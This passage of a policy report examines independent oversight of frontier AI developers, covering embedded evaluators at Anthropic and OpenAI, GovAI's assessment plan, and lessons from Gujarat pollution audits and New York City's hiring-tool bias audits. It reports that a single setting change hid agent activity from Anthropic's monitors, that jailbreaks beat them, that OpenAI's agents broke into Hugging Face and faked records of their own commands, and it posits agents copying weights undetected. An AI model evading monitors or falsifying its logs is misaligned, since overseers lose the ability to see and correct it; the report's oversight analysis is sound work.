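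These dates make it easier to notice if a company does nothing, but their order is odd. A company must hire its auditor a month before it needs even minimum standards for the controls the auditor will check. Auditors who arrive early could improve the standards, but they would then be judging a system they had helped to design. As Stan points out, the auditors also have no deadline for finishing.

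The accord gives companies until December to "hire" an "auditor or evaluator", but it is unclear whether an unpaid evaluator would count. METR, the best-known evaluator of loss-of-control risk, takes no money from AI companies. If unpaid evaluators do not count, the deadline would favour commercial firms over evaluators that do not depend on the companies' fees.

### Evaluators with a desk in the office

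The accord sets no minimum level of access, so either a week of document review by one auditor or a year-long stay by a team could satisfy it. Some developers have gone further and let in embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside a company with nearly the same access as an employee.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research institute GovAI, compares these evaluators with the resident inspectors whom American regulators place in slaughterhouses, nuclear power stations and the largest banks. The comparison is useful for working methods, but it makes the AI evaluators' position look stronger than it is, because they are there by invitation and lack the legal authority a meat inspector has to be on site.

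METR carried out the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer in March 2026. One of its employees spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the AI agents Anthropic uses internally. Changing a single setting disguised the source of an agent's activity, and the monitors then ignored that activity. They also missed the activity of subagents, the helpers that an agent can start, because of a bug that Anthropic fixed within 24 hours of learning of it. Simple jailbreaks also worked against the monitors. METR called the problem with the setting "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, and an evaluator who could only send prompts to a model from outside would not have found it.

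In the next embedded assessment, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, four more than planned, investigating the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. They had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries to review, so they delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable and cost about $400,000 to run. They estimated that about 10% of the activity of OpenAI's agents was missing from the transcripts. In about 7% of the transcripts they reviewed, OpenAI's agents had used tricks to fake the record of their own commands. The investigators could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms.

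Both assessments found things that the companies' own published accounts would not have revealed. But one was a pilot, the other took place after the damage had been done, and neither company had promised another assessment.

### Anthropic's arrangements with METR and Accenture

In a September essay, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators permanently and proposed that every frontier company do the same. On 15 October, the company announced that a METR team had started work (Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026)). According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team has six members, and Anthropic provides them with equipment, workspace and access to its internal tools.

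Anthropic says that it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything that bears on safety. Some of this information could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. The evaluators can see this material and then publish evidence and reasoned conclusions about the risks.

Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions. That is a clear improvement on the spring, when Anthropic could have blocked METR's review of its risk report. The company can still require redactions. Amodei proposed limiting these to security-sensitive, legally privileged or commercially sensitive information and third parties' confidential information, so that a company could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable.

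Under Anthropic's rules, evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR easily meets the financial requirements, since it is funded by donations and takes no fees from developers. Its operational independence is harder to judge, because the team works on Anthropic's equipment and METR needs the company's consent to see anything.

Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a non-profit that specialises in biological risks, and with the consultancy Accenture, and it is in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. Accenture is a different kind of evaluator from METR. In December 2025 it announced a partnership with Anthropic to help businesses adopt the company's models. Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic for its survival, so it could pass a test of financial dependence, but it has a reason not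 to embarrass a partner whose products it helps to sell. Charnock and colleagues recommend a rule against significant commercial ties, which would deal with that problem better than a rule against dependence.

No one has settled how to pay for this work in the long run. Few evaluators have donors like METR's, and Anthropic suggested government grants or pooled funding in June. Experiments with other kinds of auditors suggest that who pays them can change what they report.

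### What METR could publish

On 5 November METR published two results of its work with this deeper access. One, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed with the company's August report that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low. But the evaluators thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, a finding that a company with a veto might well have tried to block.

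The other was a study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely share their highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

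Anthropic's reason is plausible, since a study of how a company does research faster is bound to contain things that competitors would like to copy. But an exception for "commercially sensitive" information can be very wide, and on this subject it covered most of the best evidence. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers had to rely on METR's judgement where another expert might have disagreed.

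The table of redactions is a good practice that human rights assessors could copy when a company withholds most of their report, as Meta withheld most of the India assessment.

### What other companies have promised

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, followed Amodei in promising to give independent evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support without committing to anything. Charnock and colleagues, who reviewed these statements in September, mention no similar promise from Google or Meta. Both companies then signed the accord, but they can keep its promise of an outside auditor without giving evaluators employee-like access.

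The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has endorsed embedded assessments and published the minimum conditions they must meet to be credible. OpenAI has the most practical experience with these assessments after Anthropic, because of the Hugging Face investigation.

### GovAI's seven questions

The GovAI paper, published eight days before the accord, is the most detailed plan so far for embedded assessment. Two of its eight authors, Charnock and Tlaie, had also proposed the three levels of access for testing models. Charnock and colleagues identify seven questions that a developer and its evaluators should settle before they start.

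| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What may evaluators examine? | Monitoring of the company's own AI agents; limits on what those agents can do; model alignment | All three as a minimum |
| How do they get information? | Computer systems, staff, documents | All of these, with the same access as employees who do similar work |
| How long do they stay? | A fixed period, until the work is done, or continuously | Continuously |
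| When do they investigate? | When the company likes, on a schedule, after certain events, or unannounced | Continuous work, plus targeted investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| What terms apply? | Rules on access, security, independence and legal protection | Agree on all of them in advance; evaluators keep editorial control |
| What does the public learn? | Nothing, that a review took place, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter, with narrow redactions |
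| Who hears about serious concerns? | Nobody in particular, a senior safety employee, the board, or the government | The senior employee first, then the board or another oversight body |

The argument for keeping evaluators inside a company continuously is that findings go out of date. Developers keep changing their models, what their agents may do and how they monitor them, so a monitoring system that passed in March may have a new gap by May. A permanent team could also check whether a repair still works months later, and would already know the company's systems if an incident occurred. The drawback is that evaluators who work alongside the staff for a year may become reluctant to criticise them. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating evaluators, or having the evaluators' colleagues outside the company review the findings.

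Companies should grant evaluators' requests for more information by default, and give a specific reason if they refuse one. This matters because outsiders often learn what to ask for only after they have begun. At OpenAI, the investigators had to ask how the company had assembled the data it gave them, and then requested a fuller set of transcripts.

Working on site also helps with security. Remote testing of sensitive systems usually requires login details that an attacker could steal, while an evaluator on site can use a company laptop in a locked room. Companies may worry more about what evaluators learn by accident, from a conversation in a corridor or a message thread about something else. To ease this concern, evaluators can promise not to join a competitor for a set time, as some bank examiners and auditors must.

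An AI company might also fear that an evaluator's notes will help someone sue it. After a data breach at Capital One, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over a security consultant's report on the breach. Charnock and colleagues answer that developers will largely have to accept this risk, since an assessment that could never reveal wrongdoing would give no assurance. Companies that refuse to host evaluators avoid the risk, which is a strong argument for making assessments compulsory.

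The developer would then say publicly which recommendations it accepts, when it will carry them out, and why it declines the rest. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to a body such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust or OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. Charnock and colleagues would eventually also have concerns reported to government when these bodies fail to act, but they concede that this may be hard to arrange while assessments are voluntary.

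This is the weakest part of the plan, though more because of the law than the paper. Suppose evaluators find that a company's agents can copy its model weights undetected, and the board decides to keep the agents running. The evaluators could say so in the next quarterly report, unless the company redacted the details as security-sensitive. They could not make the company stop, and they might have no official to tell. The plan would at least give whistleblower protection to individual evaluators who reported such a danger to the authorities.

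### Do the evaluators provide real oversight?

In October, Evelyn Aswad asked in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (2026) whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. Aswad is a human rights lawyer who has served on the Oversight Board that reviews Meta's content decisions, so she knows from experience how a company can give its critics a formal role.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it is not independent enough, has too few staff, and has no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic cannot revoke. Gyges wrote this a month before the team started, so the criticism is of the plan, not the team's work.

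Gyges questions METR's independence, quoting its own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties to a client would probably have to step aside. GovAI replies that so few people have the necessary skills that banning everyone with a past connection would leave hardly anybody, so evaluators should disclose and manage their ties instead. That is reasonable for a pilot but less satisfying as a permanent arrangement, because disclosing a friendship doesn't remove its influence. Using several organisations would help more, if at least two of them examine the same subject.

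The point about staff is partly about scale. Six people is a large increase from one, but the OpenAI investigation covered a single incident and still produced more material than its investigators could read.

Gyges is right about the evaluators' authority, since Anthropic invited METR and can ask it to leave. The evaluators' main power is to publish, which has some value because the public would probably notice if a team that Anthropic had announced so prominently disappeared. The November review suggests that METR is willing to disagree with Anthropic. But Anthropic does not have to act on published criticism, and the Belfer Center seldom found a documented response when it looked at past evaluations.

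Another objection, aimed more at the accord than at METR, is that nobody vets the auditors. The companies have until 31 December to hire them, a year before California must publish its criteria for verification organisations. In the meantime, a company can choose anyone it considers suitable. The objection is fair, though firms that sell assessments have an interest in raising it, because licensing would keep out some of their competitors. Brundage and colleagues would address it with a public body that inspects auditors, but the United States has no such body for AI.

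In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Outside scientists could then form their own views and judge which evaluators are competent, and companies would find it harder to get away with hiring friendly ones. Competitors could also learn enough about each other's safety methods to copy them.

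This would work without a licensing body, but it depends on how much evidence the company lets the evaluators disclose. Cotra published the argument in September, and in November Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence on research acceleration. When a company redacts that much, someone with access to the full version has to check the evaluators' reasoning. A government institute such as CAISI or a second evaluator could do this.

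Cotra also doubts that "verifying" and "auditing" are the right aims yet. Companies' claims about loss of control are too vague to prove or disprove, and scientists have no settled way to measure whether an AI system would try to undermine human control. Cotra would rather have outsiders investigate open questions, as scientists do. If Cotra is right, an auditor hired under the accord can check whether a monitor was switched on, but can't tell with much confidence whether it would catch a model that was trying to hide.

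Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes. Embedded work is particularly hard to repeat. Other evaluators could repeat the work six people did over months inside Anthropic only if the company admitted them too, whereas anyone with the same model can rerun a published test.

### A team that could assess rights

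GovAI's minimum scope covers a developer's own use of AI but not discrimination or labour rights, which are also missing from the risks Mascellino lists in the accord. Yet an embedded team would be well placed to examine some harms that other assessors struggle to see. It could read users' complaints, find out which languages the company tests, and ask why managers approved a sale to a police force. When Amodei said he did not know how the US military had used Anthropic's system in Iran, an embedded assessor could have checked what the contract allowed the company to ask, and whether anyone had asked. Under the UN Guiding Principles, the findings would help determine whether the company had contributed to a harm or was only linked to it.

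METR's specialists are not trained for this work. A rights team would need at least:

- **A human rights lawyer,** with help from specialists in discrimination and privacy law, to judge how severe a harm is and how the company is involved in it.
- **People experienced in interviewing victims,** who know how to avoid putting them in danger and can work in the languages concerned.
- **A data analyst** who can draw a fair sample of conversations and remove identifying details before anyone reads them.
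- **A machine learning specialist** to test whether a suspected problem comes from the model, a filter or the customer's own software.
- **Experts on particular places and uses,** brought in as needed.

One example is a model that employers use to rank job applicants. The analyst and the machine learning specialist could check inside the developer's company whether staff had tested the model on applications by people writing in a second language, and what they did with the results. The lawyer could read staff messages about whether to warn employers. Meanwhile, interviewers would look for rejected applicants through unions and migrants' groups, because the developer has no record of who they are. If applicants described a pattern that the developer's tests had missed, the specialist could design a new test the same week.

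The security rules for embedded evaluators would interfere with the interviews. GovAI suggests company-managed devices, logs of evaluators' activity and limits on what they take off the premises. These rules protect model weights but could expose a witness. A refugee who describes how a government used a chatbot to identify her relatives needs to know that neither the developer nor its government customer can read her statement. The team therefore needs separate rules for company secrets and testimony. The company can control the devices that hold its secrets and ask for redactions, but the evaluators should keep testimony on their own computers and have the right to withhold witnesses' names from the company. They should also warn witnesses that a court might order the evaluators to hand over their notes.

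## Evidence from Gujarat and New York City on who should choose and pay auditors

Under the White House accord, each company chooses its own outside auditor, and under the Digital Services Act, large platforms choose and pay theirs. Nobody has run an experiment on whether these arrangements distort audits of AI companies, but four economists ran one on audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. New York City has required yearly audits of automated hiring tools since 2023, and researchers and the state comptroller have examined how well the requirement works.

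### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered that factories likely to pollute heavily submit a yearly environmental audit to the state's pollution regulator. Each factory hired and paid its auditor, who had to visit in three seasons and measure pollutants in the wastewater and boiler smoke.

Gujarat's audit system already had several safeguards that experts now propose for AI auditors. The regulator certified audit teams, reviewed their certificates every two years and could strike off an auditor who filed false reports. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Yet plants often paid too little for a genuine audit. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that they paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most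 common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. Some auditors apparently reported readings they had never taken.

The economists and the regulator ran an experiment on 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose 233 plants for a new system, which ran in 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 went on hiring their own auditors. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
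- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, not from the plant. This covered the average cost of the work and left a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. These repeat measurements are called back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings were most accurate, judged by the back-checks, earned 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

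### False reports and pollution

Near the end of the second year, the college engineers also repeated readings at a sample of the plants that had hired their own auditors, without warning the auditors. For airborne dust, the auditors had reported 7% of readings as over the legal limit, but the engineers found 59% over it. The auditors had reported a suspicious number of plants as just under the limit.

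| Dust readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Plants that hired their own auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Plants in the new system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors hired by the plants falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut that share to roughly 5%. Some false reporting continued, since auditors still reported far more plants as just under the dust limit than the engineers did.

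In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues found that these firms reported more pollution at plants assigned to them than at plants that had hired them. Because the same firms reported differently under different incentives, the difference can't be explained simply by the new system attracting more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audit, plants in the new system polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). For organic pollution in wastewater, a fall of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre, where the legal limit is 30. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants, and capping the highest 1% of readings roughly halves it. The improvement was mainly in water rather than air, and it came from the worst polluters. The share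 of readings within the legal limits hardly changed.

The regulator's response to violations probably explains this pattern. When a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, the regulator threatened to close it or cut off its power in over 70% of cases. When a plant was less than 50% over, it did so in under 10%. Honest audits therefore changed behaviour where plants had reason to fear these penalties.

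### Why nobody knows which change worked

Every plant in the new system got the whole package, so the experiment cannot show how much each part contributed. The sample was too small to test the parts separately, and Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depended on each other. If auditors earned more but faced no back-checks, they could take the extra money and still invent readings. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable even with back-checks. An assigned auditor whose fee didn't cover the laboratory costs would have a reason to skip the measurements.

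The accuracy bonuses began a year after the other changes, which provides some separate evidence of their effect. When they started, reported pollution at plants in the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations, with no similar jump at the other plants. This part of the study was not randomised, so something else that changed at the same time may have caused the jump.

The experiment did not separately estimate the effect of changing only the source of payment. Pooled funding for AI evaluators, one of the options Anthropic has suggested, would not by itself change who chooses the evaluator or whether anyone checks its work. The study also lasted only two years, and the engineers might eventually have colluded with the auditors. Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefit of lower pollution at $7,300.

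### New York City's bias audits

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers and employment agencies from using an automated tool to screen people for jobs or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. They must also post a summary of the results online and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least 10 business days in advance. They can be fined up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, says in *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* that the detailed rules took effect on 5 July 2023.

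New York City's law bars auditors who helped to develop, distribute or use the tool. It also bars those who have an employment relationship with the employer or the tool's vendor, or a significant financial interest in either. But the employer or vendor still hires the auditor, as plants did under Gujarat's ordinary system, and the law does not provide for back-checks.

The audit compares how the tool treats people by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates each group's impact ratio by dividing its selection rate by that of the most selected group. Suppose 400 men and 300 women apply, and the tool selects 200 of the men (50%) and 105 of the women (35%). The impact ratio for women is 35 ÷ 50 = 0.70. If the tool gives scores instead, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median for all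 applicants.

In American discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 is a common sign that a hiring process needs investigation. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer whose tool scored 0.70 could publish the figure and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although other discrimination laws would still apply.

A good impact ratio can also hide discrimination, because auditors may combine data from several employers. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for engineering jobs, and another 100 of each apply for nursing jobs. A hiring tool selects 60 men and 30 women for engineering, and 30 men and 60 women for nursing. Overall it selects 90 of the 200 applicants of each sex, so the impact ratio is a perfect 1.0, but within each occupation it is 0.5. In *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, Dunham (2026) reports a Stanford study that found hiring tools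 can pass bias audits and still discriminate by race and role. The audit also doesn't have to cover age, disability or first language, so it could miss a model that marks down people who write in a second language.

### Employers decide whether the law applies

Local Law 144 covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the city's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other evidence. An employer that gives a program's score 40% of the weight and the CV and interview 30% each therefore needs an audit, while another employer using the same program doesn't if it weights all three equally. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their use of a tool, and applicants have no formal way to challenge that decision.

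For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023, as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each search. The researchers found 18 employers that had posted an audit and 13 that had posted a notice to applicants.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law by not posting an audit. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have decided that their tools fell outside the definition. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' enquiries, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The researchers call this "null compliance", because outsiders cannot tell whether a missing audit is a violation. Their sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent employers of, say, warehouse workers.

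The audits that employers posted looked good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But in interviews for a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fell below 0.8, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. A plausible reason, according to *Null Compliance*, is that a poor ratio could become evidence in a discrimination lawsuit, which might cost far more than the maximum fine of $547,500 a year for breaking Local Law 144. The published results may therefore make hiring tools look fairer than they are.

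Public audits remained rare. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) searched for every audit made public up to November 2024 and found 44 reports, from only about 2% of the 500 largest American companies.

### The comptroller's review and the law today

In December 2025, New York State's comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 published bias audits and found one problem, but the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same audits. The department had not consulted the city's technology office about the audits.

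DCWP also relied on complaints, which often failed to reach it. When the comptroller's staff called the city's hotline about automated hiring tools, operators misdirected 75% of the calls. A more basic problem is that applicants who don't know a program rejected them have no reason to complain. DCWP accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations and agreed to interview companies and watch demonstrations of their tools where appropriate.

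The law remains in force, and enforcement may become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that DCWP has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The agency also has more money, more staff and a new division for research and data analysis. The firm advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees. It is too early to tell whether any of this has led more employers to post audits.

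### Who should choose and pay AI assessors

Choosing an assessor and paying one are separate powers. A developer could pay for an audit without choosing the auditor if a public body assigned the auditor and set the fee. It could also choose an assessor without paying a fee, as Anthropic did with METR. The Gujarat reform took both powers from the plants, and an AI law could do the same. The money for assessments could come from four sources.

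When the developer pays, the business that creates the risk bears the cost, and the fees can be enough to support a whole profession. But an assessor who reports bad news may lose the client, as X's first auditor did after criticising X's risk management. California's SB 813 forbids fees that depend on the result, but an assessor would still want the developer to renew its contract.

Under a pooled levy, every large developer would pay into a fund that a public body would use to hire and assign assessors. Six audits at $5 million each would cost $30 million a year, and an equal share would be less than 1% of revenue for any company that California counts as a large developer. The weakness is that so few companies would pay in. If the levy were proportional to revenue and one developer earned half the total, that developer would supply half the fund and have a strong reason to lobby whoever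 ran it. The Gujarat experiment is only indirect evidence for a levy, because the researchers raised the money for the central pool themselves.

The British and American governments fund AISI and CAISI from taxes. A publicly funded assessor does not need the companies' money, and the state can give it legal powers that no private assessor has. However, ministers can change its priorities, as they did with AISI, and can cut its budget. Governments also use AI, so an assessor that examined how a model helped the army or the police would be investigating its own funder. This conflict matters more for human rights than for biological weapons, because the state is often accused of violating rights.

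**Philanthropy.** Donations allow METR to refuse fees from developers, and donors can fund research into questions that neither companies nor governments want to ask. But a few donors decide which harms get attention, and an assessor may have to close if they lose interest. Donations also don't give the assessor the right to enter a company.

Nobody has compared these four arrangements for frontier AI. For compulsory audits, the best choice is probably a levy, with a public body assigning the auditors, because this is closest to the system that worked in Gujarat. Grants and donations suit more open-ended research, which has no standard to audit against. However the work is funded, somebody should repeat part of the assessors' work, since the improvement in Gujarat may have depended on such back-checks.

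New York's experience also suggests that the law should define which companies need an audit in terms they cannot easily reinterpret. California's thresholds for computing power and revenue do this better than New York's phrase "substantially assist". New York's experience further suggests that assessors should send their reports directly to a regulator, as Gujarat's auditors did, so that a company cannot pay for an audit and then withhold the report.

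### Where the comparison with pollution fails

Two competent engineers who sample the same pipe should get similar readings, so a consistent gap between an auditor's readings and the back-checks suggests the auditor is cheating or careless. Frontier AI has no equally settled measure of danger. METR's time-horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol varied more than twentyfold depending on how the model's cheating was treated, so two honest assessors could have reported very different figures. A bonus for accuracy, like Gujarat's, might then reward assessors for agreeing with each other.

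Discrimination has a more standard measure, the impact ratio, but the auditor still has much discretion. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that under Local Law 144, the auditor largely decides how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Back-checks of AI audits would work best on plain facts. A second assessor could check whether the company ran a test on the date it gave, whether the tested model was the one in use, or whether every employee in a survey had answered the question.

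AI also has only a handful of frontier developers and few organisations that can test their models, whereas the Gujarat experiment involved 42 audit firms in its first year. Random assignment might mean choosing at random between two candidates, one of which used to work for the company. Random back-checks would be unreliable too. If there were six audits a year and each had a 20% chance of a back-check, there would be about a one in four chance that none were checked in a given year (0.8<sup>6</sup> ≈ 0.26). It would be better to repeat a small part of every audit.

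Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where it takes time to learn a client's business, as it does with frontier developers. They also note that an auditor's reputation may matter more in a market with few firms, because each has more to lose. But they think recent American history shows that reputation does not keep auditors reliable without public oversight.

AI assessments also require more secrecy than pollution audits, because a report on how to defeat a model's safeguards could help competitors and criminals, while a wastewater reading is of little use to either. Each extra assessor who sees such a report could leak it, so back-checks carry a security risk that they did not have in Gujarat. The second team could work on the developer's premises to limit leaks, but it should report to the public body that appointed it, because a developer that could redact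 the back-check could hide a disagreement between the two assessors.
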